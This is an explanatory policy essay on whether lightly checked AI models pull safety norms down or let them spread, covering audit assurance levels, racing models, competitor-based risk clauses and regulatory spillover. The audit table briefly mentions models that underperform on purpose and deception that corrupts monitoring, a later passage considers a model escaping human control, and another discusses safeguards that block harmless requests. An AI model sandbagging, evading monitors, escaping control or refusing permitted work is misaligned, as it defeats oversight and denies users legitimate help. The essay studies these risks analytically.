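# Whether a low-assurance tier of AI models pulls safety norms down or lets them spread

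## What a low-assurance tier is and where AI has one

A low-assurance tier is the part of a market in which sellers offer little evidence that their product is safe, while other sellers of similar products offer much more. Foods and medicines have had such tiers for decades. In AI, the products are models, trained programs that write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on their own. Some developers test a new model for dangerous abilities, bring in outside experts before release and publish what they found. Others release a model with little more than a page of benchmark scores. How these lightly checked models affect the careful developers is an open question. Those developers may cut back their own checks to keep up, see rivals adopt their practices, or carry on as before.

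Assurance means the evidence that a model is as safe as its developer says, and the checking of that evidence. Models with a lot of assurance are in the high tier, and models with little are in the low tier.

### Assurance, safety and capability

A model can be safe without anyone having shown that it is. Suppose a small company trains a modest model to turn recipes into shopping lists and releases it without testing it. The model very probably cannot hurt anyone, but a buyer would have no proof of that.

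Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the reverse case, a model that plenty of evidence showed to be dangerous. Anthropic kept it from the general public and said that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In later testing, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write working attack code for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, counts Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing.

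In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of AI companies, in which an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. They expect published audits to report better safeguards than that, because companies get a chance to fix problems before the results come out. Assurance and safety tend to go together in practice for the same reason. For example, British and American government testers have found faults in unreleased models that the developers then fixed.

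Capability is also separate from assurance. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored at 55 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had scores of 53. The score measures how well a model performs tasks, so it doesn't show how long Moonshot spent looking for ways to misuse the model.

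### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how far an outsider can rely on an audit's conclusion. An audit reaches a higher level when the auditor takes fewer of the company's claims on trust.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What auditors do | What can still escape them | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
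| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its programming interface, with safety filters on and off; a little internal paperwork | Run their own tests for dangerous capabilities; make limited attempts to break the safeguards; interview key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; feasible in January 2026 |
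| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the system's internals; samples of training logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's own tests; look for models that underperform on purpose; confirm that the audited model is the one in use | Trouble in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
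| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, internal messages about safety, any process or decision | Monitor continuously; review training runs and releases as they happen | Elaborate deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supply | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; physical sites at short notice | Verify the hardware, destroying sample chips to look for tampering; inspect unannounced; pay bounties to whistleblowers | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

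The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed large investments starting soon. The levels differ in what an auditor could sign. At AAL-1, an auditor might sign a statement that three weeks of testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own test results were reproducible and that the company followed its own release procedure. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and is meant to be reliable even if the company is actively trying to cheat.

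In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be the highest level reached in current practice, and recommended it as a baseline for every developer within a year of the state of the art. A careful developer at that time had, at best, a few weeks of outside testing that relied heavily on the company's own statements, and a developer in the low tier had only its own tests or none. The tiers do differ, but both are near the bottom of the scale, so careful developers have fewer safety practices to lose, and the others have fewer to copy, than the word "tier" suggests.

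The scale also leaves out much of the low tier because it covers only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights (the trained numbers that make the model work) to themselves. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so an outside tester can examine its internals without permission and in that respect starts with more access than an AAL-1 auditor gets. But the download doesn't include training logs or records of past incidents, and the tester has nobody to interview, so they can learn almost nothing about the company behind the model.

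### The lines that divide the market

When people speak of a less guarded tier, they most often mean open-weight models as opposed to closed ones. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, can filter requests, and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once weights are public, the developer can do none of this for the copies already released. Safeguards trained into an open-weight model can be removed with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to the joint report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. A test of those safeguards at release therefore may not apply to the copy a given user is running.

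Open-weight models are not necessarily low-assurance, though, and at least one has had more official attention than most closed models from small companies. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu. It concluded that the model probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at release but was still well short of the strongest closed American models.

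American state laws place heavier duties on larger AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, which include publishing a safety framework (a policy on which capabilities require which safeguards). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue figure, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and also covers large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. Until then, developers above the thresholds must disclose more than those below them,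 but no state requires an outside check. On the AAL scale, a published framework that no one has verified counts only as the company's own claim.

In Europe, the dividing line is whether a developer has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers were not on the list. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act when it sells in the EU and has to prove compliance some other way, so a missing signature is weak evidence of low assurance.

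These lines divide developers differently, so sorting models into two tiers by any one of them will misplace some models. Amazon signed the code, has revenue far above $500 million, and released the weights of its model Ergo in December 2026. Alibaba also has revenue far above the American thresholds and publishes the weights of its Qwen models, but it did not sign the code.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

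Some companies now give different customers different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Axios reported that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its cyber-capable models, giving unrestricted access only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners.

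The mechanism was clearest when the pair was first released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that detect requests on certain topics and send them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted in some areas. The filtering lowers performance even on harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on one coding benchmark, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

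Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards, which are the safety filter and the vetting of customers. Mythos has fewer safeguards, but that doesn't make it the low-assurance tier, because a low tier lacks evidence and most of the evidence about these two products applies to both. Their weights are identical, so a test of what the weights can do is a test of both products. Anthropic also published a single system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, for the 5.1 pair. Even an AAL-1 auditor would switch the safety filters on and off, and so examine both products in one engagement.

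The split between Fable and Mythos could also become a split in assurance. Independent researchers can test Fable freely, but few have access to Mythos, and Brundage and colleagues point out that such restricted versions limit what testing the public product can reveal. If outside checks covered only Fable, vetted customers would be using the less examined version. The vetting also needs checking, because the safety of Mythos depends partly on who is given access.

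### How large the low tier is at the end of 2026

Nobody counts models by level of assurance. The usable figures are for open-weight models, which overlap with the low tier without matching it.

Open-weight models are close behind closed ones in capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Because this lag grows by a day every day, Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag at launch has not shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index,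 put the average lag for early 2026 at four months. All these figures leave out models that the closed laboratories have built but not released, so the true lag is probably greater.

The lag looks longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for harm than a general score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had stood six to seven months before. AISI had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee rejects the assumption that Chinese models stay safely six months behind, citing mainly an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. The two findings are compatible,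 because that report covers one skill and Barry's index is broader. On either finding, an ability that a careful developer thought too dangerous to release was available for download within about half a year.

The best source on who uses these models is the same House report, which followed a seven-month investigation. The two Republican committee chairs who wrote it want the US government to back American open-weight models, and their language about China is heated, but the facts about adoption come largely from the companies. Start-ups and Fortune 500 firms are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. At Airbnb, such models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*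 (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and thinks it could take six months to replace one that is built into a larger system.

The total use of these models is unknown. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures don't capture this use, and a downloaded model can be built into another product under another name. Some of these users also do their own testing. The House investigators reviewed internal evaluation records, so a model with little public assurance may have had a fair amount of private checking by the company that runs it. That checking helps the company but not the next firm to download the same weights.

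### Erosion, spread and separation

A safety norm is a practice that developers treat as expected, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release. Either the low tier or the high tier could affect the other's norms, and each effect would produce different evidence.

Erosion means that high-tier developers weaken their safety practices because the low tier exists. A developer might drop a test, cut outside experts' time from weeks to days, or raise the level of danger at which a safeguard applies. Such a change counts as erosion only if it can be traced to less-checked rivals. The developer may say that they were the reason, or its framework may let it relax its practices when a competitor releases something similar without safeguards. Without such direct evidence, one would check whether developers who lose customers to the low tier cut back while others don't.

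Much loosening of safeguards would not count as erosion. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious, accepted that they would sometimes stop harmless requests, and promised to reduce such errors. If Fable blocks less next year because the filter has become more accurate, Anthropic's safety practice has not eroded. If companies leave a well-checked model for a cheap unchecked one, the average level of assurance in the market falls, but this isn't erosion either, because no developer has changed anything. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to ignore security for the sake of lower upfront costs. Such choices by buyers would lead to erosion only if developers responded by doing less to assure safety.

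Spread means that the low tier adopts the high tier's practices. The clearest sign would be an open-weight developer that starts to publish dangerous-capability tests, or to invite outside evaluators in before release, when no law requires it. Spread can also happen through governments, when one copies another's strict rule and applies it to its own developers. If a government acts for its own reasons, such as an accident at home, it raises the floor (the minimum that law or the market imposes on every seller), but this isn't spread because the high tier's example played no part. A developer can also appear to adopt the high tier's practices by publishing a framework in the approved format while running none of the tests it describes.

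Separation means that each tier keeps its own practice and neither changes the other's. It is the hardest outcome to establish because the evidence for it is a lack of change, which is informative only if change was possible. The best open-weight models are about three months behind, and large American companies use them daily. If the careful developers kept their practice steady under that pressure, it would be real evidence for separation, whereas it would show very little if open-weight models were years behind and had few users.

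One norm can also erode while another spreads, so it is more useful to track individual practices than a developer's general attitude. New frameworks and newly published tests are public, but a developer that quietly shortens its testing has no reason to announce it. An AAL-1 audit would probably miss the change, since auditors at that level cannot detect practice that departs from the documents. AAL-2 auditors can, in the areas they examine. As long as most outside checking stays at AAL-1, spread will tend to be easier to see in the public record than erosion.

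## The case that a low tier pulls safety norms down

A low tier could erode safety norms by pushing developers to rush their checks. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a developer that held back a finished model for a three-month audit could lose most of its lead over a free alternative. Safeguards can also look pointless once someone else offers a similar model without them. And buyers who worry about safety can move to a careful developer, which gives them less reason to demand better standards from everyone else.

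### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, and papers on AI races still build on it. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

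Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n when there are n teams. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of s = µ/(en), and the teams settle there, or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each takes half of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team can then expect half of what it would get if both took full precautions, but neither would gain by being more careful alone.

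The formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The last column is closest to the AI market, where public benchmarks show roughly how capable each team is. The leading team's safety then depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can increase its precautions without being overtaken until these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e. At e = 1, a lead of 0.5 allows half of full precautions, and a lead of 0.1 allows a tenth. So the leader becomes less careful as the second team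 catches up, because the second team could cut its safety to overtake, even though it never wins and may never make that cut.

The model has one race, one winner and one kind of disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it also assumes that a disaster hurts every firm equally, but most harm from AI is spread unevenly. If an AI system helps a thief empty a stranger's bank account, the developer loses much less than the stranger does, so for ordinary harms developers are probably more tempted to cut safety than the table suggests.

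The teams in this model choose once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and ask when they would hold back without a government forcing them to. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a steady rate g, which is slower than a firm's top speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

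The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. If racing carries a disaster rate below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slower pace. Above (1 − g)α = 1, the slower pace is stable and constant racing isn't. Between 0.5 and 1 both are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone. If both firms slow down, each loses some growth but faces a weaker rival, so its net loss is α − β. A firm that slows down alone loses the full α.

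The example assumes a disaster rate of 0.9. If two evenly matched firms both keep to the threshold, they earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit, compared with 0.345 if both race. But a firm slightly ahead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, so it would rather race too.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, after a lag L. A firm could then race in secret and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacted. When the risk is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the lag is short. With the values above and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 beyond the threshold, the lag can be at most about 0.6 of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, according to Fudenberg and Koh's formula. They suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside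 evaluator track their unreleased models.

Such tracking is a form of assurance, and low-tier developers offer little or none. A careful developer may therefore race against a rival that does not intend to race, because it cannot confirm the rival's intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which would lengthen the lag further.

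This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who conclude that knowing more about rivals usually raises the risk. The results differ because teams that can respond to each other's choices can use information about a rival to reward restraint and punish cheating, while teams that choose only once can use it only to decide how many corners to cut.

Some rivals may not respond to anything. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that each suspect the other may never stop. When trust is low enough, the firms continue until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both would have stopped together. Two heads of AI companies described their position in similar terms in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could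 enforce it.

A low tier also adds competitors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that share the danger of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. Two laboratories put 11% of their computing into making AI more capable, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most Gan allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. These figures come from a scenario that assumes a 75% chance with three laboratories at full speed, so only the direction means much. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead of taking a share of a fixed total, each may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

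More safety work doesn't remove the pressure either. If all three laboratories had to spend 25% of their computing on safety instead of 5%, they would race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan makes the same point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

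One good reply to the racing argument is that customers could take away the reward for cutting corners. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams divide the market according to their speed, but a team that ignores safety loses all its customers if customers find out. If skipping precautions doubled a team's speed, it would take two-thirds of the market from one careful rival instead of half. But if the chance of exposure were above a quarter, its expected share would fall below the half it could get by taking precautions. That chance is probably low for AI models today, since most outside checking is still at AAL-1.

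The legal scholar Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the lead isn't worth having. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so Abiri argues that a country that gave up its safety rules for speed would soon lose its lead as well. This is a strong argument for governments that think in decades, but a company may care a lot about a few months. In Gan's model, a three-month head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by only about a quarter, and the laboratories race anyway. But Gan chose the size of that effect to reproduce a fast race, so it isn't evidence of how much real companies value a lead.

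Open-weight developers, who are part of the low tier, may even slow the race. Gan calculates that if every laboratory published its capabilities findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. Open-weight developers fall short of this because they release models after a delay and keep some research private. The empirical studies of labour, environmental and financial rules provide evidence on whether competitors behave as any of these models predict.

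### When an unguarded model is already available

Even a developer in no hurry might weaken its safeguards if it judges a model by marginal risk, the risk the model adds compared with some baseline. The baseline can be what people can do without AI, the models of an earlier year, or the developer's own previous model. These comparisons are usually sensible, but a competitor's model is a more troublesome baseline because a careless competitor makes the developer's own model look safer.

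In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) looked for this comparison in company safety frameworks. Thirteen organisations had published frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of the frameworks used the comparison, explicitly or implicitly.

| Company | Framework then in force | What it allowed |
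|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures; would then press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, subject to several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Might adjust security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
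| Meta | February 2025 | Counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Asked whether a model helped materially more than public research or existing tools, which might include other models |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for the approach. Anthropic argued that if another developer had already created the danger, its own contribution would be small. OpenAI argued that its safeguards can do less good when a rival has none. Before changing those safeguards, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival.

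If two companies release equally dangerous models, Meta's test, read literally, counts neither as critical, because the catastrophe could still happen if only one of them existed.

A company that relies on this reasoning has to show that its rival's model has passed the danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues think each is hard to show. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had passed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Companies also keep some safeguards confidential and lack good methods for measuring even their own. Commercial pressure tempts them to overrate a rival's capabilities or underrate its safeguards, and either mistake would justify weakening their own.

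Outsiders can judge open-weight models more easily. When the rival is an open-weight model, the argument depends mostly on whether total risk would stay the same, which varies by type of harm.

Suppose a rival has 10 million users and a careful company has 500 million. Suppose also that a model without safeguards harms one user in a million, for example through bad medical advice, and that the careful company's safeguards prevent all such harm. The rival's model harms 10 people. If the careful company drops its safeguards because the rival has none, the number of people harmed rises from 10 to 510, and the additional 500 are all users of the careful company's model.

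Suppose that 50 people want help with a cyberattack. If all of them know about the rival's unguarded model and can easily switch to it, dropping the safeguards changes very little. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to hold. The attackers must know about the unguarded model, which is doubtful because some will know only the famous products. Switching must be easy, but running an open-weight model takes hardware and some skill. And having both models must be no more useful than having one, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models have different strengths. If ten of the 50 would never have found or managed to run the rival's model, dropping the safeguards adds ten attackers.

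The reasoning is weakest for the danger that a model escapes human control. If one unguarded model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two escapes is about 2%, and two escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

Small increases in risk also add up. If ten companies in turn each raise total risk by 5%, which each considers negligible compared with the existing level, total risk ends up 63% higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. They also describe a faster version, in which one company's defection leads several others to lower their safeguards at once.

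A fixed limit would prevent the slow decline. If total risk could never rise more than 5% above its starting level, the first company would use up the allowance, leaving none for the others. Aviation has a limit of this sort. The US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Most AI developers lack even a limit of their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept in terms an outsider could check. Frameworks also change, which makes a slow decline harder to track. Anthropic, for example, removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

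The companies have a better defence than the brief gives them, because safeguards that block harmless requests can drive people to an unguarded competitor. In the example above, suppose strict safeguards made 200 million users leave for the rival. The rival's model would then harm 210 people. If lighter safeguards kept everyone and let through one harm per 10 million users, the total would be 60. So some loosening in response to a rival can make people safer, though removing the safeguards altogether would raise the total to 510.

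OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival also limits the damage. Two companies that both made this promise could not keep undercutting each other. But both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, which is a weak limit when users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards so cheaply.

The law might do more to keep companies from dropping their precautions. Williams and colleagues point out that if a company recognised a danger, guarded against it and then stopped because a competitor did, it would find it hard to call the resulting harm unforeseeable. They draw a comparison with a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its precautions would have changed nothing, but some courts would hold all five liable.

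### Careful buyers leave

The economist Albert Hirschman, in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, described how dissatisfied customers can either leave or stay and complain. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively. When the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, for instance, the public schools lose the people most likely to press for improvement.

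The sociologist Andrew Szasz applied a similar idea to health hazards in his 2007 book *Shopping Our Way to Safety*. Americans who worried about pollution and pesticides bought bottled water, filters and organic food. Szasz argued that because they felt protected, they put less pressure on the government to clean up the water and food that everyone else used.

A bank or hospital that worries about unsafe AI models can buy from a well-checked developer, and then it has less reason to campaign for rules on other developers. The same is largely true of a company that privately tests the open-weight model it uses. If enough careful buyers protect themselves in these ways, minimum standards stay low, and developers in the high tier keep competing with developers that spend little on safety.

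But exit doesn't by itself lower standards in the high tier. Buyers who move there help pay for its testing, which makes those standards less likely to erode. A bank also can't fully protect itself by buying a high-tier model, because criminals can attack it with an unchecked model whichever model it uses. It should therefore have a lasting interest in a higher minimum standard. Szasz's shoppers had such an interest too, because bottled water didn't improve the water they washed in, but he thought they lost sight of that interest.

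The psychology is also less certain than Szasz suggests. In a 2012 study of American consumers, Margaret Willis and Juliet Schor found that people who shopped according to their principles were more politically active than others, even allowing for their past involvement. This counts against the idea that such shopping usually stops people from campaigning, though it doesn't prove that it leads them to campaign. Hirschman himself later wrote that exit and protest had strengthened each other in East Germany in 1989, when mass departures helped bring those who remained onto the streets.

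Careful developers can also lobby for a higher minimum safety standard instead of their customers, since it would bind their cheaper rivals. Anthropic's framework promised such lobbying if the company ever lowered its safeguards because of a competitor. But this lobbying also serves the developer's commercial interest. Fudenberg and Koh report that when AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the established firms and their profits.

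## The case that strict norms spread

Strict standards can spread far from where they began when careful firms lobby for rules that bind their cheaper rivals. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after a state with a large market and often strict rules. A firm that wants to sell in such a market has to meet its rules. Once it has paid to do so, it would like its own government to adopt the same rules, because it could then make one product for both places and its local competitors would face the same costs. Environmental groups want stricter rules for their own reasons and often lobby alongside the firm.

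Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, reviewed later research and concluded that the effect is most likely when the strict market is large compared with the exporter's own, its rules are much stricter, adapting costs little compared with the value of access, and the rules concern the product rather than how it is made. The cost condition explains two trade disputes. When the EU moved against fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps, Canada tightened its rules, and the United States did so to a lesser degree, because the change was cheap. When the EU banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States kept its rules and lost the exports because changing would have been expensive.

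Assurance does not easily meet the condition about products. A country that buys steel has little influence over how clean the furnace is, because steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one. Testing AI models raises the same problem, since an untested model can have exactly the same weights as a tested one. A strict market can get round this by making evidence of testing a condition of sale, much as the EU did with the traps.

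### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied Vogel's idea to the European Union. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the EU can set rules for the world without treaties or other countries' cooperation, and Bradford developed the argument in a 2020 book of the same name. The effect is "de facto" when companies apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere, and "de jure" when other governments write similar rules into law. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gives five conditions for the de facto effect.

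The first is a large market. Firms that sell a lot in the strict market will spend a lot to stay there. EU rules on recycling cars influenced Japanese and Korean carmakers, which had a strong presence in Europe, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars there. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) puts the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, which is enough to matter to a company like OpenAI or Google. But a developer earns nothing when a European downloads its open-weight model for free.

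A strict market also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act allowed fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the Commission expected each member state to hire only one to 25 extra staff to enforce it, and most makers of "high-risk" systems would have assessed their own compliance. A law like that could produce a lot of safety paperwork that nobody outside the companies checks.

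The third condition is a preference for strict rules. The strictest rule tends to prevail because a product that meets it usually satisfies the laxer ones too. If different places are strictest on different points, a firm that can't make separate versions of its product may have to meet a combination stricter than any one government required. The strictest AI rule doesn't have to be European. Illinois will require audits, and their findings would be just as informative in Ohio or France.

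Fourth, the rules must apply to something that can't easily leave, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. If the EU taxed financial trades heavily, traders could move to another financial centre, but consumers, including those who use AI, mostly stay where they are. The draft Act also covered imported systems, so a developer could not escape it by moving its headquarters. Open-weight models weaken this condition, since a European can download one from a developer that does no business in Europe.

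The last condition is that the product can't easily be split into a strict version and a lax one. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal couldn't go ahead anywhere, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle can also be technical, as when Google had trouble isolating its European data, or economic, as when Dow decided to make all its chemicals meet EU rules. DVDs were easy to split, because film companies could give discs different region codes. Only some parts of an AI model are easy to split.

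There is less evidence that companies' compliance leads governments to adopt the same rules. Bradford expects exporters that have adapted to EU rules to lobby for them at home, as in Vogel's theory. Siegmann and Anderljung found that researchers had demonstrated this for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management. Governments more often copy EU law because they think it is well made or want their rules to be compatible. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, likewise treats foreign copying of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as separate from companies' voluntary compliance. Copying a law may not change much. More than a dozen countries imitated the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, which had led to little litigation even in Europe.

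### A forecast made before the law was final

Siegmann and Anderljung used a version of these conditions to predict which parts of the AI Act companies would apply outside Europe. They wrote in August 2022 about the Commission's draft, and the EU didn't adopt the Act until spring 2024.

| Product or rule | Would companies extend it abroad? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other products already under EU safety law | Likely, if the requirements were new | Device makers usually sell one product worldwide, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
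| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Depended on the final law and on whether compliance meant changing a model's basic training |
| Tools for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | These uses are controversial, so a good reputation is valuable |
| Biometric identification; legal software | Perhaps | Buyers might see EU compliance as a sign of quality |
| Credit scoring, education, policing, critical infrastructure | Unlikely | Suppliers and rules were already national or regional |
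| Telling users that they are talking to a machine | Weak effect | Cheap to do everywhere, but also cheap to leave out |
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Companies would simply not offer them in Europe |

They also thought requirements for risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were fairly likely to spread, because companies pay much of the cost only once and can use the results elsewhere. They thought rules on training data were likely to spread too, unless those rules forced companies to train on European data, in which case companies would need separate models.

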